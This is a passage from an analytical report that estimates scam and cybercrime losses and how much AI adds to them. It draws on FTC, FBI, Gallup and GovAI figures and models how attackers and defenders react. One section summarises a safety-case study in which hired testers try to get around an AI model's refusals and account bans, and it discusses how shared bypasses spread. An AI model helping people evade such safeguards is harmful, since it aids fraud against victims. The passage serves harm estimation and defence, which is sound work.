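| Operator's profit | about $355,000 | about $1.14 million |

The number of victims rises 2.4-fold while the success rate per conversation falls by four-fifths. Someone who tracked only the success rate would conclude that AI had made the scam less effective. If the operator kept the old filter, cheaper conversations would raise the profit to about $589,000 without adding any victims, so all the extra harm comes from loosening the filter. Even if conversations cost nothing, the operator could add only the remaining 1,820 viable people.

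Cheaper conversation also makes small groups worth pursuing. Herley shows that if the viable people in the earlier example are split among 20 different scams instead of all falling for the same one, the share of them that attackers can profitably pursue drops from 34% to about 2%, because the victims for each scam are so rare. Making conversation 20 times cheaper would bring that share back to about 34%.

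In *I Do Intend to Deliver*, the average simulated conversation cost about 1.5 cents, including the buyer's side. At that price, a scammer who takes $35 from each victim could answer everyone and still profit if one person in 2,300 paid. Real conversations may be longer, and a working scam has other costs. Low prices also help newcomers keep going after repeated failures. A thousand fruitless conversations would cost $15 at 1.5 cents each, compared with $20,000 at $20 each.

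Scams that require a conversation may have become more common. *Read This Paper to Get $50 Million* (2026), a study of text-message scams described on Reddit, found a sharp rise between 2022 and 2023 in scams that ask for a reply. Chatbots became widely available at the same time, but the timing alone does not show that they caused the rise.

Wrong targets can still be expensive when labour is almost free. *The Promise of Strategic Agentic Scambaiting* (Satyam, Siadati and colleagues, 2026) models AI agents that pose as victims until the scammer reveals a bank account or cryptocurrency address, which defenders can then report. In this model, scamming becomes unprofitable once the fake victims exceed a certain share of targets. As an invented example, suppose 1% of the respondents who never pay are fakes, and each costs the operator a payment account worth $500. The average non-payer then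 costs $5 in lost accounts, over 300 times the price of the conversation. If the scam takes $35 from each victim, about one respondent in eight would have to pay for answering everyone to be profitable, so the operator would again have a reason to filter.

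## What victims lose, and the totals against which AI's share is judged

Analysts use records of past losses to estimate the loss per successful attack and to judge whether a rise due to AI would be large compared with existing harm. Published totals for online crime and scams in the United States in 2025 range from $15.9 billion to $148 billion. Much of the gap comes from how each organisation allowed for victims who never report to the authorities.

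### Complaints, surveys and vendors' estimates

The lowest totals come from complaints. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), the US consumer protection agency, keeps a complaint database that includes reports from nearly 180 outside sources. According to the FTC's *The Rising Scam Economy* (2026), consumers filed 3 million fraud reports in 2025 and reported losing $15.9 billion. The FBI's *2025 IC3 Annual Report* (2026), from the bureau's Internet Crime Complaint Center, lists about 1 million complaints and $20.9 billion in losses, including losses to businesses. Adding the two totals would count some losses twice, because the FBI passes some of its complaints to the FTC.

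Nobody knows the total number of complaints. Orrick's *GAO reports continuing lack of agency coordination to combat fraud* (2026) summarises testimony from the Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits the government for Congress. The GAO found that at least 13 federal agencies work on scams without coordination and collect data too inconsistently to calculate the total.

Most victims never appear in these records. Gallup's *United States of Scams* (2026), a survey of 5,173 US adults, found that only 13% of scams had been reported to the FTC or federal law enforcement. Victims more often told their bank (55%). Those who report to federal authorities have usually lost more than those who don't. The reporting rate was 3% for losses under $125, 11% for losses of $125 to $2,000, and 20% for larger losses.

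Complaints can also misstate the loss. The FBI's figure of $1.4 billion for recovery scams may be too high, because it may include what victims lost in the original scam. Its ransomware figure is too low, because it normally leaves out lost business, wages, equipment and outside repair work, and some firms report no loss. The FBI received 3,611 ransomware complaints in 2025 with losses of $32 million, or about $9,000 each, whereas the ransomware model described earlier assumes $815,000 per successful attack, mostly in recovery costs.

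Surveys reach people who never complained, but they depend on memory and candour. They also miss people who don't yet know they have been scammed, such as someone whose fake investment account still shows a profit. Gallup asked only about the costliest scam in each household and only about adults, which makes its total too low. It also counted money that victims later recovered, which makes the total too high as a measure of final losses, though two-thirds of victims recovered nothing.

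Security companies also publish estimates, often higher ones. TechRadar's *Scams are getting so much more efficient* reports an estimate by F-Secure that 40 million Americans fell victim to scams in a year, compared with Gallup's 15 million. Different definitions may explain much of the gap. Gallup counted only people who lost money, and F-Secure found that 52% of victims lost money. If that share applies to the 40 million, about 21 million lost money.

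### Why the average has to be a mean

The median loss in Gallup's survey was $500, and the mean was $5,578, about 11 times as much. The median better describes a typical victim's loss, but estimating total losses requires the mean, because multiplying it by the number of victims gives the total.

Gallup calculated its total from respondents who had been scammed themselves, leaving out other members of their households. They made up 5.8% of the sample and had lost an average of $4,371. With 267 million adults in the country, that gives

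267 million × 5.8% × $4,371 = about $68 billion.

Using the $500 median instead would give less than $8 billion. Most of the missing $60 billion comes from a small number of very large losses. The same pattern appears in complaints. In a report on older consumers, the FTC (2025) notes that 13% of the people who reported losing money in 2024 had lost $10,000 or more, and that their losses made up 93% of all the money reported lost.

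The mean is hard to measure for the same reason. Only about 300 of Gallup's respondents had been scammed themselves. One more victim who lost $500,000 would have raised the mean by about $1,650 and the national total by about $25 billion. Gallup's 95% interval for the total is therefore wide, from $33 billion to $114 billion.

The mean loss and the number of victims also have to describe the same group of people. The average loss per FBI complaint was $20,699. Multiplying that by Gallup's 15 million victims would give more than $300 billion, which is too high because people with large losses are more likely to complain to the FBI.

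Total harm can rise even when the mean loss per victim falls. If AI created ten million new victims who lost $50 each, the mean in Gallup's data would drop by about two-fifths, while the total would rise by $500 million.

### Correcting for people who don't complain

The FTC has tried to estimate total losses by dividing the losses reported in complaints by the share of losses that people report. It took the shares from a study that matched customer records from nine FTC fraud cases against the complaints database. About 2% of victims had complained in cases with average losses below $1,000, compared with 6.7% in cases with higher average losses. None of the nine cases had an average loss of $10,000 or more, so the FTC had no measured rate for the largest losses. It therefore made two estimates for 2024, one assuming that 6.7% of victims with losses that large complain and one assuming that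 all of them do.

| Loss per person | Reported | Estimate if 6.7% of the largest losses are reported | Estimate if all of the largest losses are reported |
|---|---|---|---|
| Under $1,000 | $0.15 billion | $7.7 billion | $7.7 billion |
| $1,000 to $10,000 | $0.8 billion | $11.8 billion | $11.8 billion |
| $10,000 or more | $11.8 billion | about $176 billion | $11.8 billion |
| Total | $12.8 billion | about $196 billion | about $31 billion |

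The two totals differ by a factor of six only because they assume different reporting rates for one group. Neither assumption is very plausible. In Gallup's survey, a fifth of victims who lost $2,000 or more had reported it to federal authorities, which falls between the two assumed rates. Applying that rate to the bottom row gives a total of just under $80 billion, close to Gallup's $68 billion for the following year. The agreement is encouraging but rough. Only 59 of the scams in Gallup's survey had reached federal authorities, and people who lose their retirement savings may report it more often than people who lose $2,000.

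The Consumer Federation of America's *Americans Lost an Estimated $148 Billion to Online Scams & Crimes* (2026) gives the highest total for 2025. It also corrects for underreporting, and its total is about 7.1 times the losses in the FBI's complaints. Its estimates for cryptocurrency losses and AI-enabled fraud are also about 7.1 times the FBI's, so the federation seems to have used one multiplier for everything, even though reporting rates vary with the size of the loss.

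### Eight billion dollars or nine hundred million

In 2025 the FBI began to label complaints that contain AI-related information. It found 22,364 such complaints, with losses of $893 million. Gallup asked victims whether the scam had included AI or a deepfake (a fabricated video, image or voice), and they said yes for 12% of scams. If those scams cost as much on average as the others, they account for 12% of $68 billion, or about $8 billion.

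| US figure for 2025 | All losses | Losses linked to AI |
|---|---|---|
| FTC, consumer reports | $15.9 billion | |
| FBI, complaints | $20.9 billion | $0.9 billion |
| Gallup, survey | about $68 billion | about $8 billion (calculated) |
| Consumer Federation of America, adjusted complaints | $148 billion | $6.3 billion |

Gallup's data thus imply about nine times as much AI-linked loss as the FBI's complaints, because Gallup's total is 3.3 times the FBI's and its AI share of 12% is 2.8 times the FBI's share of 4.3%. The AI shares may differ partly because Gallup asked every victim about AI, while many people who file a complaint may not think to mention it.

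The federation's $6.3 billion is the FBI's $893 million multiplied by the federation's usual factor, so it adds no new evidence about AI to support the $8 billion.

Sampling error alone makes the $8 billion estimate uncertain. Across Gallup's interval for total losses, a 12% share ranges from $4 billion to $14 billion. The 12% also comes from only 472 people who reported a scam in their household, so the true share could easily be 9% or 15%.

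The assumption of equal losses matters about as much. If a scam with AI costs victims twice as much as one without, AI scams account for 21% of the money lost, and the $8 billion becomes almost $15 billion. If it costs them half as much, the figure is about $4 billion. The FBI's complaints seem to support the higher figure, since the average loss is about $40,000 in those that mention AI and $20,700 in all complaints. But investment fraud, where losses are unusually large, makes up nearly a fifth of the AI complaints and only 7% of all complaints.

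Comparing losses within each type of crime removes most of the difference. The average loss to investment fraud is about $145,000 in complaints that mention AI and $118,500 overall. For romance scams, the average is lower in complaints that mention AI, at about $30,000 compared with $40,000 overall. These figures don't support the claim that AI generally increases the loss from each fraud. Even the gap for investment fraud could arise because people who lose more write longer complaints, which are more likely to mention AI.

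### What a mention of AI can and cannot tell

Victims see only part of what a scammer does. They may notice an odd face in a video call, but they can't tell whether software translated the messages or chose them as a target. Gallup warns that victims may find AI hard to detect. A victim may also mistake a human scammer's well-written message for AI writing.

Only 16 of the 3,611 ransomware complaints mention AI, and those 16 report no losses. For one kind of ransomware attack, estimates from the simulated experts in the SaferAI study imply a 2.5-fold rise in harm from the AI available in October 2025. The complaints can't be used to check this, because victims have no way of knowing how the gang wrote its code.

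For investment fraud, the FBI contrasts the $632 million lost in complaints that mention AI with more than $8 billion lost overall, and concludes that many victims don't realise AI was involved. The gap alone doesn't prove this, since it would be the same if the other scammers had used no AI. Interviews with insiders are better evidence. All 34 whom Gressel and colleagues asked about AI reported using ChatGPT daily. The FBI attributes cryptocurrency investment scams, which cost victims $7.2 billion in 2025, largely to the Southeast Asian crime syndicates described earlier. If all of these syndicates used ChatGPT as those insiders did, AI played some part in most of that $7.2 billion loss, which is several times the loss in all complaints that mention AI.

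AI can play a part in a scam without causing the loss. If a scam worker asks ChatGPT to correct a sentence, the victim might have paid anyway. Suppose AI was involved in $8 billion of losses, and victims would have lost $6 billion of that to the same scammers working without it. The uplift, or the loss that AI added, is then $2 billion. We can't get the $6 billion figure from complaints or surveys, because it describes what would have happened without AI.

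Some frauds use the promise of AI to attract victims. The FTC has taken action against companies that made false claims about AI's ability to earn money for their customers. A victim of such a scheme could truthfully tell the FBI or Gallup that it involved AI, even if the seller had never used an AI system.

These distinctions tend to disappear when others repeat the numbers. The FBI's $893 million total covers complaints "reporting AI-related information", but Infosecurity Magazine's *Over $17bn Lost to Cyber Fraud in the Last Year, Warns FBI* describes it as money that victims lost to AI-enabled fraud. The label is also somewhat imprecise. The FBI's breakdown by type of crime accounts for only $799 million of the total, and its report gives two different figures, $659 million and $742 million, for losses involving both AI and cryptocurrency.

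### Between 23 and 970,166 victims

Another approach is to collect reports of individual incidents, as aviation authorities do with accidents. Mengesha, Owen and colleagues (2026) tried this for several kinds of harm in *A Pragmatic Classification Framework for AI Incident Monitoring*. They asked, among other things, how many US residents lose money each year to online investment scams that use deepfakes.

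They started with the AI Incident Database, a public collection of news reports. A language model read each entry, decided whether it fitted the question, and estimated the lowest and highest number of victims it could represent. Adding up the matching entries gave these ranges:

| Year | Matching entries | Victims |
|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 13 | 13 to 1,101 |
| 2025 | 21 | 23 to 970,166 |

The highest figure for 2025 is about 42,000 times the lowest. The lowest amounts to roughly one victim per entry, while the highest probably comes from one or two entries that describe a whole trend instead of a single event. Mengesha and colleagues found such entries when they asked a similar question about chatbots and self-harm. That count rose from 2 in 2024 to at least 10,014 in 2025, and nearly all of the increase came from two entries, one of them based on a statement by OpenAI about how many of its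 users showed signs of suicidal thoughts. The deepfake figures are therefore not evidence that the maximum number of victims grew almost 900-fold in a year.

Because the database covers only what journalists report, Mengesha and colleagues use it to set a minimum and use other sources for a best estimate. For deepfake scams, they used the roughly 62,000 complaints the FBI received in 2025 about cryptocurrency investment fraud, which the bureau associates with synthetic media. Older FTC surveys found that only 4.8% of fraud victims complain to a government body or a Better Business Bureau (a private consumer organisation), so the researchers multiplied the number of complaints by about 20 to estimate 1.24 million victims. They acknowledge that nobody can tell how many of the complaints involved deepfakes.

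The reporting rate is also doubtful here. It comes from surveys between 2005 and 2017, and the median loss in the 2017 survey was $100, whereas the average loss in the cryptocurrency complaints was about $118,000. Gallup's results suggest that people report large losses more often. Its rate of 20% for losses of $2,000 or more would give a multiplier of 5. A stricter analyst might also count only the investment complaints that mention AI.

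| Complaints used | Multiplied by 20 | Multiplied by 5 |
|---|---|---|
| 61,559 about cryptocurrency investment fraud | about 1.2 million | about 308,000 |
| 4,356 about investment fraud that mention AI | about 87,000 | about 22,000 |

These two choices alone change the estimate by a factor of more than 50. The largest value is hard to reconcile with Gallup's survey. If 1.24 million people had each lost $118,000, the total would be $146 billion, more than the top of Gallup's interval for all scams against US adults. So either there were far fewer victims or those who didn't complain lost much less than those who did.

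Mengesha and colleagues mainly wanted to know whether the danger per encounter was growing, so they compared the number of victims with the number of people exposed to such scams, which corresponds loosely to a success rate. They judged that both numbers had probably increased, but could not establish which had increased faster, so they classed the trend as unclassifiable. That seems right, and it is more useful to a policymaker than a midpoint between 23 and 970,166.

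### GovAI's estimate for the world

AI developers sell their systems worldwide, so US totals are not enough to judge the effect of a new model. Estimates of the global cost of cybercrime range from tens of billions to tens of trillions of dollars a year. *Estimating Global Yearly Cybercrime Damage Costs*, by the AI governance research organisation GovAI, reviews 27 of these estimates. It notes that security vendors' headline figures may be inflated because the vendors have a commercial interest in them, and that other estimates use questionable methods. It then builds its own estimate from three parts.

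| Part | Source | Yearly amount |
|---|---|---|
| Money taken from individuals | US academic survey of victims, scaled to the world | about $200 billion |
| Losses and response costs of businesses | UK government survey of businesses, scaled to the world | about $200 billion |
| Spending on defence | Global cybersecurity spending | about $100 billion |

The total is about $500 billion, with a 90% interval from $100 billion to $1 trillion. It includes online fraud as well as hacking. It leaves out stolen intellectual property, damage to reputations and harm to national security, because these are hard to measure.

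GovAI preferred surveys to complaints because surveys reach victims who never report, and to economic models because surveys need fewer assumptions. But GovAI then scaled national survey results to the world by economic output, which relies on the large assumption that losses are proportional to output. Britain produces roughly 3% of the world's output, so an error of $1 billion in the British figure becomes an error of about $30 billion in the global one. Scaling up from Britain and the United States could overstate losses elsewhere if criminals prefer rich countries, or understate them if poorer countries have weaker defences and lose more relative to their size.

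Gallup's survey provides a partial check on the first row. The United States accounts for about a quarter of world output, so its $68 billion in losses would correspond to about $270 billion worldwide. Gallup's sampling error alone gives a range of about $130 billion to $460 billion, which includes GovAI's $200 billion. But the check assumes, as GovAI's figure does, that losses are proportional to output, so it can't test that assumption.

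### What another $100 billion would mean

Some AI companies treat $100 billion in damage as a level that requires further safeguards. GovAI points out that raising cybercrime by only 20% would add that much to a baseline of $500 billion. The percentage depends on the baseline, which is uncertain by a factor of ten. The last column below shows how much each of the four terms in the harm formula would have to grow if all four grew equally.

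| Yearly damage without the new AI | Rise that adds $100 billion | Growth needed in each term |
|---|---|---|
| $100 billion | 100% | 19% |
| $500 billion | 20% | 4.7% |
| $1 trillion | 10% | 2.4% |

A developer who accepts a small baseline will therefore think the threshold is far away, since AI would have to double all cybercrime to reach it. A developer who accepts the largest baseline should worry about increases of a few percent, which no test of a model's abilities could reliably detect. GovAI notes that AI could reach the threshold just by making existing kinds of attack more efficient.

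The total includes $100 billion of defence spending, which is not a product of operators, attempts, success rate and loss. If AI left that spending unchanged, the other $400 billion would have to rise by 25% to add $100 billion. If companies instead doubled their security budgets out of fear of AI, the total would rise by $100 billion without any more successful attacks. Anyone using the estimate for a threshold should decide in advance whether such spending counts as harm caused by AI.

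The threshold may not apply to a yearly total. GovAI observes that companies' safety frameworks typically cover single large events, as California's SB-53 does. The code of practice under the EU's AI Act requires developers to assess the risk of enabling "large-scale sophisticated cyber-attacks", and GovAI thinks this could include many additional smaller attacks.

### Why the rise might not show

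If AI added 20% to cybercrime losses next year, reported losses would probably rise, but they have been rising anyway. Losses reported to the FBI grew by 26% in 2025, and those reported to the FTC by about 24%. Some of that growth may already be due to AI, but the FBI only started labelling AI-related complaints in 2025, so it has no earlier figure for comparison.

A change in reporting would look the same as a change in crime. If the share of losses that people report went from 6.7% to 8%, reported losses would increase by about a fifth with no additional fraud. The FTC cites research showing that redesigning its complaints website substantially increased the number of reports. Agencies also change their definitions, and splitting or merging categories can create an apparent trend in each one.

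Repeating Gallup's survey would avoid the reporting problem, but a 20% rise, from $68 billion to $82 billion, would lie well within the present interval of $33 billion to $114 billion. By a rough calculation, Gallup would need to survey about 120,000 adults in each of two years, instead of 5,173, to have even a 50% chance of detecting that rise. It would still have to show that AI had caused the rise.

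GovAI therefore suggests watching for signs other than total cost, such as AI-generated code in malware, discussion of AI tools on criminal forums and changes in the labour that fraud operations use. For example, if scam compounds stopped advertising for speakers of European languages but victims kept receiving messages in those languages, software would probably have replaced the speakers. This sign could appear well before the loss statistics changed, but it would not show how much more money victims were losing.

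## How defenders and attackers react, and what that does to the estimate

If AI makes an attack more profitable, more criminals will attempt it, and if losses grow, banks and firms will improve their defences. The harm formula includes neither reaction. It does not link the number of gangs to the success rate, and the damage it calculates can grow tenfold while every firm's defences stay the same.

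Fabien Roger, an AI safety researcher, raised this objection with the team behind the SaferAI models in an online discussion. He expected the number of attacks to jump when attacks pay well, and each further attack to achieve less as defenders who are losing money respond. He also pointed out that criminals use up the easiest targets first, and that governments or companies might intervene drastically if damage were visibly heading very high. He thought each of these effects could change the total enormously, which was one of his reasons for asking experts about the total directly.

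The team largely agreed, and said the static nature of its models was probably their biggest drawback. It had kept the terms independent because linking them would require more numbers from the experts, who might estimate them badly. The ten quantities in the ransomware scenario form 45 pairs, so asking about each pair once would nearly double the 50 or so estimates that each expert already gave.

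### Links between uncertain terms

Suppose an analyst thinks two situations are equally likely. In one, 1,000 operators succeed in 2% of their attempts, and in the other, 2,000 operators succeed in 4%. If each operator makes one attempt, the first situation produces 20 successes and the second 80, for an average of 50. Multiplying the average number of operators (1,500) by the average success rate (3%) gives only 45. Treating the two quantities as independent therefore understates the average by a tenth, because the success rate is higher when there are more operators.

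In a simulation, an analyst can restore the link between terms with a copula, a function that makes high draws of one term tend to occur with high draws of another. The SaferAI team takes each draw from a single expert, which also keeps part of the link.

Neither method shows what would happen if AI raised the success rate. The number of operators and the success rate might be high together only because both depend on how good the criminals' software is. To predict a reaction, the analyst needs a rule for how one term responds when another changes, and must avoid counting the reaction twice. For example, an expert who estimates how many gangs there would be with a certain AI system may already have considered how much money those gangs could make.

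### Two reactions in numbers

The simplest assumption about attackers is that the number of operators rises in proportion to the success rate. Harm is then proportional to the square of the success rate, so doubling the rate quadruples the harm. If doubling the rate brings in only 41% more operators, harm rises 2.8-fold.

The response could also be stronger than proportional, because criminals care about profit. If an average attempt brings in $100 and costs $80, the profit is $20. Doubling the success rate raises the income to $200 and the profit to $120, which is six times the original profit. But the need for a money launderer would still keep some newcomers out.

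For defenders, let X be the yearly harm in millions of dollars if nobody strengthened their defences, and H the harm that actually occurs. Suppose defenders respond to losses by reducing the success rate, so that

H × (1 + H/100) = X.

The 100 sets how strongly they respond. When actual harm reaches $100 million, they have cut the success rate in half. Solving for H gives

H = 50 × (√(1 + X/25) − 1).

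If X is 100, H is about 62. If AI then triples X to 300, H rises to about 130, a factor of 2.1. An analyst who tripled the observed $62 million would predict $185 million, which is over 40% too high.

Both reactions can happen at once. The table shows the results in this invented case when AI doubles the success rate attackers would have if defences stayed the same.

| Who reacts | Harm before | Harm after | Increase |
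|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody | $100 million | $200 million | 2 times |
| Attackers only | $100 million | $400 million | 4 times |
| Defenders only | $62 million | $100 million | 1.6 times |
| Both | $47 million | $100 million | 2.1 times |

With both reactions included, the increase is close to what the simple formula predicts, but only because the strengths chosen for them happen to offset each other. With other strengths, the formula could be badly wrong in either direction.

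If attackers react within weeks and defenders take a year, harm in the last row first quadruples to about $186 million and falls back towards $100 million only as defences improve. An estimate for the first year after a new AI system appears should therefore give less weight to the defenders' reaction than one for the fifth year.

### When more messages give the attacker away

Some defensive reactions happen within a single campaign. *Will AI Make Cyber Swords or Shields* (Lohn and Jackson, 2022), a report from Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), models phishing against one organisation. Each extra message gives the attacker another chance of a click but also gives an employee or a filter another chance to raise the alarm. In the model, the attacker succeeds if at least one person clicks and nobody reports anything.

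Let c be the chance that a message gets a click, h the chance that a person reports it, and m the chance that a machine flags it. With N messages, the chance of an undetected success is

(1 − (1 − c)<sup>N</sup>) × ((1 − h) × (1 − m))<sup>N</sup>.

For phishing without AI, Lohn and Jackson set c at 3%, h at 1.5% and m at 1%. The formula then gives these results:

| Messages sent | At least one click | No alarm | Undetected success |
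|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 78% | 20% |
| 26 | 55% | 52% | 28% |
| 100 | 95% | 8% | 8% |

In this model, an attacker's chance of success is highest at 26 messages. An attacker who sends 100 will almost certainly get a click but will usually be caught, so the chance of success is nearly three-quarters lower than at 26.

Next, Lohn and Jackson suppose that AI writes as well as a person who tailors each message, which raises the click rate to 30% and lowers the human report rate to 0.5%. The best campaign then has only nine messages and succeeds 84% of the time. If automatic detection improves to 25% per message, the best campaign shrinks to two messages and its success rate drops back to 28%.

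Even with better detection, AI can still increase the number of successful attacks. The 28% applies to an attacker who wants to get into one particular organisation. An attacker who will take any victim does better by sending one message to each of many organisations. Without AI, 26 such messages produce an average of 0.76 undetected successes. With AI and the better detector, they produce 5.8, more than seven times as many. Lohn and Jackson note that attackers could use automation to send a handful of good messages to each of many organisations, including ones that nobody would previously have bothered to target individually.

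The model also assumes that one alarm exposes the whole campaign and that each message gives filters an independent chance to detect it. If filters mainly check where messages come from, the tenth message adds little to the risk of detection. An alarm that comes an hour after someone has typed in a password may also be too late to prevent harm.

The same paper models how quickly defenders repair software. In its data, 78% of flaws had a patch before they became public, so the main delay is in installing patches. In the model, half of all systems have installed a patch 100 days after its release, and about 8% still lack it after a year. Lohn and Jackson conclude that faster installation could help defenders more than AI that writes patches. For an estimate of yearly harm, these figures suggest that defenders take months to react even when a fix exists.

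### Safeguards that use up an attacker's time

AI developers are defenders too, because they can train a model to refuse harmful requests, block suspicious conversations and ban accounts. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) shows how a developer could use a test of these safeguards to estimate yearly harm. In the paper's model, safeguards take up attackers' time. Anyone who has to spend weeks getting around them has less time for the attack itself and may give up first.

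The model takes its inputs from three places:

- Experts estimate the number of attempts per year, the damage per success, how long people persist before giving up, and how the chance of success grows with time spent if no AI is available.
- Tests of the model without safeguards indicate how much faster that chance grows with AI, and how many harmful requests a user would make per day.
- Hired testers try to get around the safeguards, which shows how much time a given number of answered requests costs. If the testers would have lost an account, the developer adds the time it takes to get a new one.

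The yearly harm is the number of attempts times the average success rate times the damage per success. The success rate is averaged over the lengths of time people are willing to spend. The uplift is this harm minus the harm with no AI.

In an invented example, 50 people a year attempt an attack that causes $10 million in damage if it succeeds. They spend half their time with the AI getting around its safeguards, so in four months they get only as far as they would in two without the safeguards.

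| Time before giving up | Share of people | Success, no AI | Success, AI without safeguards | Success, AI with safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One month | 50% | 0% | 2% | 0% |
| Two months | 30% | 1% | 6% | 2% |
| Four months | 20% | 4% | 16% | 6% |
| Average | | 1.1% | 6.0% | 1.8% |
| Yearly harm | | $5.5 million | $30 million | $9 million |

The safeguards reduce the uplift from $24.5 million to $3.5 million, although every one of them can be beaten.

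Clymer and colleagues acknowledge that some of their assumptions are false, but argue that developers can set the inputs cautiously enough to compensate. The most relevant assumption here is that the number of attempts is fixed. In their model, safeguards make some people give up partway through but deter nobody from starting, and a more helpful AI does not attract anyone new. The UK government's AI Security Institute worked on the paper, but its *Making safeguard evaluations actionable* predicts that the number of people trying to evade safeguards will grow after an AI model's release.

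If attackers react as described earlier, with attempts rising in proportion to the average success rate, the safeguarded AI attracts 82 attempts instead of 50. Yearly harm rises to $14.7 million, and the uplift is $9.2 million instead of $3.5 million.

Another assumption is that AI affects risk only by changing how long an attempt takes. An AI system might instead increase the damage from each success, and fear of the police might stop people whom a delay would not. Attempts are also independent in the model, but one person who finds a way around the safeguards can share it with everyone. Clymer and colleagues simulate that case separately. With their example inputs, the risk takes three months to pass the developer's limit because attempts take a long time to complete, so a developer who responds within a month would be in time.

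This reasoning suits slow, difficult attacks. The paper counts something as an attempt only if a beginner with less than $30,000 spends more than two weeks on it, and Clymer and colleagues say the approach is hard to apply where a few requests are enough to do serious harm. A scam worker who wants ChatGPT to polish a sentence needs only one answer to an innocent-looking request, so a safeguard has little to delay.

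### Victims who refuse to pay

Ransomware provides the longest record of defenders changing their behaviour. Coveware, which helps victims handle extortion, tracks how many of its clients pay. The share fell from 85% at the start of 2019 to 20% in the last quarter of 2025, according to *Inside the Economics of Cyber Extortion* by Veeam, the software company that owns Coveware. A later edition (2026) puts the rate for the second quarter of 2026 at 19%, a record low. Coveware's *The Silent Ransom Group Leak Shows Why Paying for Silence Fails* (2026) reports that the rate rose slightly in the third quarter, but that nearly 80% of incidents still ended without a payment.

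This is partly because more firms keep backups and practise restoring them. Firms have also learned that paying criminals to delete stolen data achieves very little. When police took over LockBit's systems in 2024, they found that the group had kept the data of victims who had paid. Coveware's *Adverse cyber extortions are more common than commonly advised* (2026) adds that companies have grown tired of mass data thefts, which can expose the same customer data more than once in a year.

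The clearest example is CL0P, a gang that steals data from many firms at once through a flaw in software they all use. Coveware's *Why Zero-Day Downstream Mass Data Extortion Campaigns are Losing Their Bite* (2026) estimates that about a quarter of victims paid in its first such campaign, in 2021. For later campaigns, Veeam reports that close to 20% of just over 100 victims paid in early 2023, about 2.5% of more than 2,000 paid later that year, and none of several hundred paid in 2024. Between the two 2023 campaigns, the number of victims grew about twentyfold, but the number who paid grew only from about 20 to about 50.

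A lower payment rate does not always mean less money for the gangs, because they can demand more from the victims who do pay. The average payment among Coveware's clients was $12,762 in early 2019 and $591,988 in late 2025. Multiplying by the payment rates gives roughly $11,000 per victim in 2019 and $118,000 in 2025, including those who paid nothing. Some of this increase may reflect larger firms among the clients. *Fewer Ransomware Victims Pay. Those Who Do Pay More, GuidePoint Finds* (Hinton, 2026) reports the opposite result for the security firm GuidePoint over the past year. The share of its clients who paid fell from 50% to 21% while the average payment rose by only a third, so the average across all clients nearly halved. But GuidePoint handled only 29 cases in the latest quarter, and about six of those clients paid.

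The fall in payment rates may also be less widespread than it appears in Coveware's figures. Veeam cautions that the figures come from its own cases and do not represent the whole market. In a survey by Sophos (2026), 48% of victims whose data attackers had encrypted paid, about the same as the four-year average. Coveware's figures also include victims whose data attackers stole but did not encrypt, and only 15% of that group paid in the second quarter of 2026. Some of the decline may therefore come from a shift towards data theft, where victims are less likely to pay.

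Worldwide figures suggest that victims' refusals to pay have held down ransomware gangs' income. Chainalysis found that claimed attacks rose by 50% in 2025 while the share of victims who paid fell to 28.8%, according to Computing's *Ransomware payments at record low*. *Ransomware Payments and Insurance Have Created a Market That Will Not Stop* (Trent, 2026) reports that total payments fell 8% to about $820 million. That drop is uncertain because it implies a 2024 total of about $890 million, while Chainalysis originally reported $813 million. An equally large upward revision to the 2025 figure would eliminate the drop.

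Total harm can rise even if there is a real fall in ransoms. In the SaferAI baseline, recovery accounts for $650,000 of the $815,000 loss per successful attack, and ransoms account for the rest. If attacks rose by half, total ransoms fell by 8%, and recovery cost as much per attack as before, total harm would rise by 38%. An analyst who measured harm by ransom payments would wrongly conclude that it had fallen slightly.

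### Why the gangs keep attacking

More ransomware gangs seem to be operating, even though lower income per attack should drive some out if they respond only to money. *Ransomware gangs keep multiplying, even as fewer victims pay* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that gangs listed a record 2,830 victims on their websites in the third quarter of 2026. The number of groups with at least one listed victim rose from 91 to 117 in a single quarter.

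These counts exaggerate the growth somewhat. Gangs mostly list victims who have not paid, so the lists get longer when more victims refuse. For example, if the share who pay falls from 30% to 20%, the lists grow by a seventh even if the number of attacks stays the same. One group in Pogorelec's figures also published a batch of cases that appear to be old, and some of the new groups may be established criminals under new names.

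Still, there are good reasons why refusals to pay might increase the number of attacks. A gang that needs 12 ransoms a year to stay together must attack twice as many firms if the share of victims who pay halves. Attacks may also take less effort than before. Coveware describes data theft without encryption as quick and low in effort, so a gang could earn less from each victim and still make a profit. The rule that the number of operators rises and falls with success is therefore too simple for ransomware, at least over a few years.

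Coveware expects some gangs to return to simpler tactics that disrupt victims' systems, because so few victims now pay to suppress stolen data. Disruption would raise recovery costs, so victims' refusal to pay, though sensible, could lead attackers to do more damage per successful attack.

### Banks and fake victims

How strongly defenders react to fraud against individuals depends partly on who bears the loss. A bank that refunds its customers has a direct financial reason to stop suspicious transfers, but US banks often do not give refunds. Satyam and colleagues cite a Senate investigation of the three largest banks that own the payment service Zelle. In 2023, these banks reimbursed 12% of scam victims who had sent the money themselves. For payments customers had not authorised, they reimbursed 38%, down from 62% in 2019.

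National loss figures are a poor test of how well banks and phone companies prevent fraud. Reported fraud losses in the United States grew by about a quarter in 2025, but nobody knows how much they would have grown without call blocking or payment checks. Losses from bank transfers can also fall just because scammers have switched to cryptocurrency. A fair test would compare losses across all payment methods between similar groups of customers with and without a given protection.

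Defenders can also target the accounts that receive the money. Many scammers use mule accounts, which are bank accounts in other people's names. *Send to which account?* (Siadati, Jafarian and Jafarikhah, 2025) evaluated an AI system that posed as a victim, wrote to known scammers and asked where to send payment. A person reviewed every message before it went out. Over five months, the system contacted 2,638 scammer addresses and obtained account details from 466, or 17.7%. About half of the scammers never replied, often because they had already abandoned the address. When the system did obtain account details, it typically took 3.3 days.

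The system's operators passed the account details to banks and the authorities. The study shows that defenders can find scammers' accounts cheaply, but it does not report how many accounts the banks closed or how much money that saved. An account that a scammer uses for only two days would often be empty by the time its details arrived.

Scammers also adapt in the model by Satyam and colleagues, growing more suspicious as the share of respondents who are fake victims rises. When that share rises from 5% to 80%, the proportion of conversations that scammers abandon rises from under 1% to 78%, and the proportion of fake victims who obtain an account falls from 39% to 3.5%. Scamming becomes unprofitable when 55% to 60% of respondents are fake, but these figures depend heavily on assumed costs and rewards.

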